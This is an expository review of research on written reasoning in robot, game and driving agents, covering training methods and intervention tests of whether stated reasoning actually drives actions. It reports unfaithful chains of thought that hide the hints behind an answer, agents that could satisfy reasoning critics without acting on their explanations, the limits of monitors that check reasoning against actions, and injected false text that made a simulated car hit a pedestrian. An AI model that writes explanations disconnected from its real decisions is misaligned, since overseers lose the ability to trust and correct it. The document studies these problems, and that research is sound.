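The weight α sets how much the thoughts count. The agent learned much faster than one that imitated only actions, and its lead grew as tasks differed more from those in training. The researchers could also halt the agent when it wrote that it would take a forbidden step. This safeguard works only if the agent does what it writes.

A model controlling a robot can write "pick up the cup" without having located the cup. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by training OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, to write an *embodied chain of thought* before it outputs an action. This text contains a plan, the current subtask, the direction in which the arm should move, and the positions of the gripper and the objects in the camera image. The researchers generated the training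 texts automatically from existing robot recordings. The success rate on tasks that differed from the training data rose by 28 percentage points without any new recordings.

The reasoning slowed the robot down. An OpenVLA action takes 7 tokens, and the reasoning raised the total to about 350. If the time per token stays the same, a robot that acted five times a second would act once every ten seconds. Zawalski and colleagues shortened the delay by keeping the plan fixed for several actions at a time.

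### Writing a plan for several actions

None of these three agents learned from rewards. GLIDER, the system that Hu and colleagues introduced, does, and it too writes a plan only every few actions. A high-level policy reads the task description d and the observation o and writes a step plan g, such as going to the kitchen. A low-level policy then acts for c steps:

g ~ π_high(g | d, o)  and  a ~ π_low(a | g, o)

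The low-level policy never receives the task description, so the task can influence its actions only through the plan. An ordinary reason-then-act model receives both the task and its own reasoning when it chooses an action, so the task can also influence the action directly.

One language model acts as both the high-level and the low-level policy, with a prompt that states which level it is working at. The high-level policy receives the environment's reward during the c steps, and the low-level policy receives 1 for completing the planned step and 0 otherwise. The low-level reward resembles the subgoal bonuses that a separate adviser can trigger, but here training also improves the planner. Each plan gets direct credit for the reward during its own c steps, and a learned value estimate accounts for later rewards.

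GLIDER learns from recordings, one part expert attempts to two parts mediocre ones. It first imitates them and then applies offline reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues removed the planning level and each stage of training in turn. These are the scores, out of 100, on unseen ScienceWorld tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Training | Acting directly | With a planning level |
|---|---|---|
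| Imitation only | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 68.3 |

The planning level added 14 points to the fully trained agent. The written plans themselves probably helped, because the planning level also added 8 points under imitation alone, which uses no rewards. Some of the 14 points could still come from the extra rewards for completed steps. The gain was smaller for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, at about 5 and 4 points. The mixture of recordings mattered more than the planning level. Training on expert attempts alone gave a score of 29.7, and training on mediocre attempts alone gave 36.0.

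### Reasoning that fades when only the outcome counts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied what happens to an agent's reasoning when training rewards only the result. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on simple games. In one, the agent chooses between two options whose names hint at their payoffs. It trained on "teacher" and "engineer", then faced "librarian" and "trader", either with payoffs that fitted the names or with payoffs reversed. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the agent acts over several turns. The researchers trained each agent with and without written reasoning and tested it on 256 fixed problems:

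| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | new names | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Choice between two options | new names, payoffs reversed | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with different symbols | 18.8% | 26.2% |
| Sokoban | larger Sokoban | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.9% | 19.5% |

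FrozenLake is a grid of ice with holes, where the agent may slide in a direction it did not choose. Reasoning helped in the single-turn game but made little difference in the longer ones. With different Sokoban symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, but the margin was barely larger than chance would explain.

The reasoning also got shorter during training. In Sokoban it fell from an average of 307 tokens to 105 after 100 training steps and 90 after 200. In the game with two options, the agent at first compared what the names "Dragon" and "Phoenix" might imply about payoffs. By step 150, it only said it would pick Dragon and then picked it. A small penalty for badly formatted replies kept the agent writing a reasoning section but did not improve its content.

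One successful Sokoban attempt shows how training can reward bad reasoning. At the start, the box is directly above the player, who has walls on both sides. The model writes that it has reached the target and must move right to push it, then outputs right, right, up. The first two moves hit a wall, and the third happens to push the box next to the target. In the next turn, the model writes that the box is on its left, though it is still directly above. Its moves nevertheless take it round to the far side of the box, and in the third turn it pushes the box onto the target and earns +1. Because training used the reward for the whole attempt, it also credited the two false descriptions.

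Reinforcement learning also worked less well than imitation on Sokoban. A model trained to imitate 1,000 solutions from a search program, without any reasoning, solved 74.6% of the puzzles, compared with 20.3% for the agent trained with rewards. On FrozenLake the two were about level, at 23.0% and 21.8%.

### Fluent text that ignores the situation

Much of the same team followed this up a year later. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that an agent's reasoning can stay long enough and varied enough to look healthy while losing its connection to the problem. They call this *template collapse*. The usual way to monitor training is to track entropy, which measures how varied the text is. Entropy splits into two parts:

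H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the text Z varies when the situation X stays the same. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the text depends on the situation. An agent that writes many different sentences, all equally suited to any puzzle, has a high H(Z | X) and an I(X; Z) near 0.

To estimate the mutual information, the researchers take reasoning written for one of, say, eight puzzles and calculate the probability the model assigns to that text given each puzzle. If the text depends on the puzzle, the probability should usually be highest for the puzzle it was written for. If the reasoning has completely collapsed, this happens only one time in eight.

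Their explanation starts from the advantage, which is 0 for every attempt when all 16 attempts at a puzzle earn the same reward. More generally, the task contributes at most a constant times √Var(R | x) to the size of an update, where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for puzzle x. The training objective also contains terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its text varied. These terms act equally on every puzzle, so they dominate when the rewards barely differ.

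Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting Sokoban puzzles by reward variance and training four agents, each on one quarter of them. The agents' success rates, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The researchers describe the decline as monotonic, which is true of their measure of mutual information but not quite of the success rates.

The remedy is to skip puzzles with little reward variance. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this filter raised the peak success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. It barely helped on two mathematics tasks, and with GRPO it lowered the FrozenLake result by 3 points. It also loses its advantage when the ice in FrozenLake is so slippery that luck produces most of the variance.

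The evidence that input-dependent reasoning causes the better results is weaker. Across training runs, mutual information correlated with success at only 0.39, although entropy did worse, at −0.11 to −0.14. In another Sokoban test, the researchers kept every puzzle but trained on only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while measured mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so an agent can evidently improve even as its reasoning depends less on the puzzle.

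### Splitting the reward between subtasks

Terzolo and colleagues address the credit problem by dividing the final reward before it reaches the learning rule. For each task, they write a list of subtasks. ScienceWorld has six, including identifying the right objects and applying scientific principles. After an attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided how it went. The grades g divide the reward R into shares:

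share of subtask k = R × (g_k − 1) ÷ Σ_j (g_j − 1)

The shares always add up to R, so the model cannot raise its total reward by grading itself generously. The program then subtracts the group's average share for each subtask. In the example with two attempts that both earn 0.4, suppose the attempt that gathers nothing gets a 1 for gathering and a 3 for interpretation, and the other gets a 5 and a 1:

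| Attempt | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage for gathering | Advantage for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to gather the items | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gathers them, misreads the result | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Finally, the program concentrates each subtask's advantage on the tokens around the turn the model named. The method depends heavily on this placement. If the subtasks have equal weight, their advantages add up to a fixed fraction of the ordinary advantage, so without the placement the method would reduce to GRPO.

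The formula also gives an attempt that earns 0 a share of 0 for every subtask, whatever its grades. In FrozenLake, every failure earns 0, so the grades cannot show that a failed attempt did one thing well. For these failures, only the named turns affect how blame is assigned.

Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared the method with plain GRPO. It gained 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8). The gains on HotpotQA, which needs a few searches to answer a question, and on a report-writing task called DeepResearch were within noise:

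| Task | Relative gain in reward | Seconds per training step, GRPO | Seconds per training step, subtask credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 26.7% ± 4.8% | 294 | 262 |
| FrozenLake | 11.7% ± 3.8% | 50 | 119 |
| HotpotQA | 1.9% ± 5.1% | 70 | 157 |
| DeepResearch | 0.7% ± 1.7% | 163 | 268 |

Grading takes time, but the method was still faster than GRPO on the longest task. It makes six initial attempts instead of ten, then retries up to three of the worst from the turn where they went wrong. In ScienceWorld, each retry only has to generate a short final part of the attempt.

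The gain over plain GRPO cannot be attributed to subtask credit alone, because the model also writes a reflection on each failure before it retries and is trained to reproduce the successful retries. The confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for differences between training runs.

The method also needs human work, since the subtask list for each task took several attempts to write. Lists that followed the stages of the task worked better than lists of general abilities such as "reasoning" and "tool use". With the general lists, the model tended to name the same turn every time.

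### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

All these methods reward reasoning based on the results that follow it. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) also rewarded the reasoning itself. It is a vision-language-action model for cars that receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and outputs the car's path for about the next six seconds.

In the first of three training stages, the model learns to output paths. Each path has 64 points, and each point has an acceleration and a curvature, so a path takes 128 tokens.

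In the second stage, the model imitates explanations paired with the paths of human drivers. NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with explanations in a fixed form, which it calls a *chain of causation*. Each explanation gives one driving decision and its visible causes, such as stopping because a car ahead has stopped. GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and people wrote the rest. Annotators had to pick the causes from the two seconds before the decision, to keep out later events.

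NVIDIA gives several reasons why imitation is not enough. The model may mention things that are not in the scene, or its path may contradict its explanation. The third stage therefore uses GRPO with three rewards:

- **Reasoning quality.** A separate reasoning model compares the explanation with the reference one and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Reasoning–action consistency.** A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and extracts the intended manoeuvre from the explanation. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
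- **Path quality.** The model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

An explanation too vague for the program to interpret also scores 0 for consistency, so the model cannot pass by being noncommittal. But the check covers only the manoeuvre. If the car slows down and the explanation cites a red light that isn't there, the explanation still passes, and only the reasoning grade can penalise the invented cause.

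To measure what the explanations add, NVIDIA trained versions of a half-billion-parameter model that differ in what they write before the path. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the human driver's path and the closest of six sampled paths over six seconds:

| Written before the path | Held-out driving clips | Challenging clips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| List of manoeuvres | 0.821 | 0.928 |
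| Chain of causation | 0.794 | 0.868 |

The explanations cut the error by about 5% on the held-out clips and 13% on the challenging ones. Listing the manoeuvres without giving reasons for them produced just over half of the gain on the challenging clips. In simulation, where the model's own driving determines what it sees next, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that outputs only paths.

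NVIDIA also shortened the delay by using a separate decoder in the car, which takes the explanation and the images and produces the whole path in a few steps instead of generating 128 path tokens one by one. The complete system responds in 99 milliseconds. However, the consistency training works on path tokens, so any agreement it produces has to carry over to the decoder used in the car.

Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning grade by 45% and consistency by 37%. Those measures closely resemble the rewards the model was trained to earn, so they were likely to improve. The model can also earn the consistency reward either by driving as it explained or by learning to write explanations that fit the path it would have taken anyway. In tests on Alpamayo models, Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved the path without improving the explanation. Yu, Feng and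 Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged a third of a later version's explanations unreliable.

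## Whether an agent acts on the reasoning it states

A driving model may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and then slow down. The text may have contributed to the braking, or the model may have chosen to brake from the camera images alone. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the agent chose its action, from *functional* reasoning, which improves the agent's performance whether or not it is faithful.

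An agent's reasoning can be faithful without improving its performance, and can improve its performance without being faithful. Suppose a DoorKey agent misreads its view, writes that the door is open, and walks into the closed door for that reason. Its reasoning is faithful but makes it fail. Conversely, learning to write explanations may teach a driving network to detect pedestrians and traffic lights, which would improve its driving even if it did not use the finished text when steering.

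Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, offer evidence that writing out its reasoning helps a driving model plan its path. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, with clean images and with eight kinds of image damage. The model could write up to 512 tokens before the path in one set of runs, but only one token in the other, which suppressed the explanation. Its paths were on average 2.06 m from the recorded paths with explanations and 2.33 m without, and explanations helped in all nine conditions. Because the comparison only removed the explanations, it can't show whether their content mattered.

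### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

An *intervention test* directly checks whether the content of an agent's reasoning affects its actions. Researchers let the agent write its reasoning z for an observation o, replace z with an edited version z′, and compare the actions that follow each. Suppose a DoorKey agent without the key writes "I need the key" and walks towards it. If the agent still walks to the key after a researcher changes the sentence to "the door is open", the sentence was not guiding its action at that step.

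The test needs controls. Putting the agent's own text back unchanged should leave the action unchanged, or the replacement procedure itself is interfering. A paraphrase shows how much the network reacts to new wording alone, so researchers can subtract that reaction:

effect of an edit = D(edited text) − D(paraphrase)

Here D is the distance between the new path and the original one. If reversing the stated decision moves a car's path by 0.9 m and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 m, the change in meaning accounts for the other 0.6 m.

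If altering the stated reasoning does not change the agent's action, the scene alone may have determined that action, and the text might still matter when the choice is less obvious. If the action does change, the agent may be reacting to how strange the new text is, so researchers also try deleting the text or replacing it with nonsense.

Researchers can also edit the scene. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model cites the tree and the clear lane beside it as its reasons for changing lanes. If that justification is faithful, the model should drive straight on when the tree is removed from the scene.

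### What language models show

Researchers first ran such tests on models that answer questions, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

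Later work measured how often a model reports using a hint that changed its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a newer model from the same company as R1, had the highest rate, so low rates are not inevitable. The measurement is rough, however, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

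*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study of models' internal activations, which found that some models settle on an answer before they finish writing out their reasoning.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's answers depend more on its stated reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer differed from the probability with the full reasoning. If the answer is already as likely after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning contributed nothing to it.

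One study trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Training improved accuracy, but the measured causal importance of the reasoning, meaning how much it affected the answer, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning ended up unimportant, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Training the model to imitate a few good chains of thought before reinforcement learning made the reasoning matter more, and so did adding a reward for causal importance. This fits the results in *RAGEN*, where Wang and colleagues found that reasoning in Sokoban got shorter during training that also rewarded only the outcome.

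### Driving models respond differently to edited text

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran intervention tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared ORION, a driving model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before planning a path, with Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1. Putting each model's own text back changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not affect the results.

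Researchers tested the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty road by replacing its explanations with invented ones. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 m on average, and text about a car ahead shortened it by 0.39 m. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the researchers inserted the text about a car at every step of a drive, the vehicle was 20 m behind its usual position after 5.9 seconds.

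ORION responded strangely. Of the handwritten texts, the only one that made it brake more than usual was the one telling it to accelerate. The researchers then took an explanation that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive:

| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking explanation | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
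| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's driving, but the meaning of the text did not. Yet ORION would have looked better than Alpamayo 1.5 in a simple comparison of text and action. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down agreed with its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13%, on the approach to a stopped car. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and actions both depend on the same images, so they agree without either causing the other. Much of Alpamayo's disagreement arose because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing down.

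CARLA's images differ from the real footage Alpamayo was trained on, which probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes they measured as upper limits.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used real recordings, which are closer to Alpamayo's training. The table gives the average change in the path, in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The last column shows how far the path moved when the model's cameras went blank:

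| Model | Text deleted | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The output of AutoVLA, another open driving model, changed most when its text was removed, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's changed when the stated decision was altered. In tests on a different set of recordings, reversing the decision moved ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did. Both studies found that the text's meaning affects Alpamayo 1.5's output but hardly affects ORION's.

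Manalu and colleagues describe the link between stated reasoning and action as weak even in Alpamayo 1.5, because its largest response to edited text was only 19% of its response to blank cameras. But blank cameras remove everything the model can see of the road, so producing nearly a fifth of that effect by rewriting one sentence is considerable.

They also compared each model's stated direction with the side on which its path ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, about what chance would give. The test probably exaggerates the mismatch because it measures sideways movement without reference to the lane. Yu, Feng and Elbaum describe a case in which the model writes "nudge left" on a road bending right. The car ends 6.6 m to the right of its starting direction, but within the lane it has moved left as stated, from 0.96 m right of the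 centre to 0.54 m left of it.

The public version of Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times less strongly than Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA tests. According to Manalu and colleagues, the public version received no reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo 1.5 did. Nguyen and colleagues credit that training for the stronger link between stated reasoning and action, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

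### When the explanation changes, so does the path

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the link between Alpamayo-R1's explanations and its paths by altering its camera images rather than its text. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare and compared the results with those for the clean images. The explanation changed in 5,443 of 15,968 cases, and in those cases the path deviated 5.3 times as much as in the rest (21.8 m compared with 4.1 m). These distances combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path and correspond to roughly 2.7 m and 0.5 m per point.

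The relationship held for every kind of damage, with ratios from 13.5 in light fog to 2.7 under the heaviest noise. This does not show that the explanation steers the car, because fog that hides the vehicle ahead can change the text and the path separately. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. The text can also change a good deal with little effect on the driving. In the dark images, 39% of explanations changed, but the average path error rose by only 0.05 m.

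### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards good paths also improves explanations. Using 200 driving scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after this training. For each scene, an annotator saw the image and both explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had predicted the better path.

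Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways positioning most reliably when it also improved the explanation. But it often improved the path when the explanations from before and after training were equally unfounded, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier one. Gains in speed and distance along the road were similar whether both explanations fitted the scene or neither did. The groups are small and the comparison involves no intervention, but it shows that a better path is poor evidence of a better explanation.

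### Five checks and a learned critic

Foutter and colleagues responded by rewarding the explanation as well as the path. They trained a driving model to write its reasoning in three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for the next move, and a manoeuvre such as "yield" or "turn right". They then defined five pairs that should be consistent. The check between justification and path catches cases where the car performs the stated manoeuvre in a way that does not fit the stated reason.

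A critic named Pinocchio estimates the probability c that each pair is consistent. It is a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example explanations, including some with deliberate errors, that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labeled. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of 100 test explanations, depending on the check. The critic scored 87% on held-out examples, with consistent and inconsistent pairs counting equally.

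The reward combines the path error with the logarithms of the five probabilities, plus a term for correct formatting:

reward = −path error + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅

If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one pair's probability drops to 0.1, the total falls to −2.72, so a single clear contradiction lowers the total far more than slight doubts about every pair.

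The table compares three planners trained on American driving scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones. One learned only from path error. Another also received a reward when a judge model found its reasoning consistent with an expert's, much as in Alpamayo-R1's training. The third used the critic.

| Pair checked | Path error only | With judge model | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
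| Description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

Foutter and colleagues report these gains as 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness, by which they mean percentage points in the row for all five checks. The critic helped most on the two checks that involve the path. It did worse than the judge model on the two that depend on reading the scene, where its accuracy was lowest. Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so the evaluation would miss any errors that Gemini consistently fails to detect.

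They also painted sudden hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 of the German scenes. The planner trained with the critic recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement therefore comes from about five scenes against three. The critic-trained planner's path was appropriate to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning was appropriate in 18.2%, so even this planner often reacted to a hazard without writing a matching reason.

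### Consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues also give a proof sketch that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They start from a strict definition, in which each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Here z₁ is the description, z₂ the justification and z₃ the manoeuvre. If the model really works this way, each step comes from the one before it, so a perfect judge would find every neighbouring pair consistent. The path can depend on the justification only through the manoeuvre, so the path and the justification must be consistent too. A model that ever fails one of the five checks is therefore not faithful in this sense.

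Even when an agent's explanation matches its action, the explanation may have played no part in the choice. ORION is nearly a real example of this, since its text and actions mostly agreed even though the meaning of the text had no influence.

Even the first half of the argument generously assumes that a step caused by another also follows sensibly from it. A DoorKey agent might write that it has no key and, because of that sentence, try the locked door. Its reasoning would be foolish and would fail the check, even though it produced the action. The definition is also too strict for any practical driving model to satisfy. If the path depended only on the words "keep lane", the model would have no information about which way the lane bends.

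### How often the explanation and the path match

People can nevertheless check consistency without looking inside the model. Yu, Feng and Elbaum collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They first judged each explanation without looking at the path. To count as reliable, an explanation had to fit the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and make logical sense.

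Fifty of the 150 explanations failed. Of these, 43 relied on something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next one. Seven proposed something unsafe and six were incoherent; some failed in two of these ways. The model did well on routine driving and badly on decisions that require working out the road layout. Its explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lanes.

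The researchers then compared the 100 reliable explanations with the paths:

| Reliable explanations | Safe path | Unsafe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path matches the explanation | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Path does not match | 19 | 7 | 26 |

Of the mismatched paths, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. If the nine unsafe paths had been distributed at random among the 100 cases, the mismatched group would have contained seven or more of them only about once in 1,000 tries. The explanation and path were both reliable and matched in 74 of the original 150 cases, or about half.

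The researchers chose scenes to cover many situations, so these rates do not describe ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the cases alone. A second annotator worked through the first 20 with the first as practice, then independently labelled 10 of the rest. They agreed on reliability in nine of those 10, but on a separate set of hazardous scenes they agreed in only 13 of 19. The study did not test Alpamayo 2 Super, a successor that NVIDIA has since released.

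### What readable plans offer people

A written plan gives a monitor more to check than a list of coordinates alone. Yu, Feng and Elbaum built an automatic monitor that gives a language model the explanation, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. A simpler monitor, which they rebuilt from the published description of Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward, caught nine and raised 13 false alarms. If the original check is about as inaccurate, many mismatches would have gone unpenalized in training.

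As a safety alarm, the monitor with Opus flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 safe ones. Monitors that ignored the explanation flagged at most four of the unsafe paths. The monitor with Opus works only if the explanation is reliable, which people had established by hand. Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo plans ten times a second. Of the judges timed, only Jev, a specialised decision model, came close to that rate, and it wrongly flagged 22 paths that matched the explanation.

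Changes in the explanation could also warn of bad sensor data. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that, under slight noise, the explanation changed in 79% of cases with large path deviations and in 4% of the other cases. Detecting a change requires the model's explanation for a clean image, which a car in fog does not have. The wording alone gives little warning, because Alpamayo-R1 produced equally confident statements that the lane ahead was clear when its images were corrupted.

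A person may also want to correct a plan, which works only if the agent acts on the corrected text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested this with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before controlling a simulated robot arm. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box":

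| Instruction | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered more than half of the performance lost to the wrong instruction, and it helped on all ten tasks. The robot still did 38 percentage points worse than with a correct instruction, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. They tested tasks where only the language identifies the goal, so edited reasoning would probably matter less where the scene makes the goal obvious.

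A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. *Do What You Say* (2025) treats this as the main bottleneck in robot manipulation. According to Yu, Feng and Elbaum, its method samples several possible action sequences, simulates their outcomes and picks one that fits the written plan, without changing the plan.

Rewarding a model for its stated reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write explanations that score well with the critic while choosing its actions in some other way.

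When an agent's actions depend strongly on its stated reasoning, an invented claim or an attacker's edit can steer it. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped without the inserted text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect. ORION's driving does not depend on the meaning of its explanations, which protects it from false claims of this kind but makes the explanations useless for understanding or correcting its driving. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching invented claims before they reach the part of the model that plans the path, or limiting how far the text can influence safety-critical actions.
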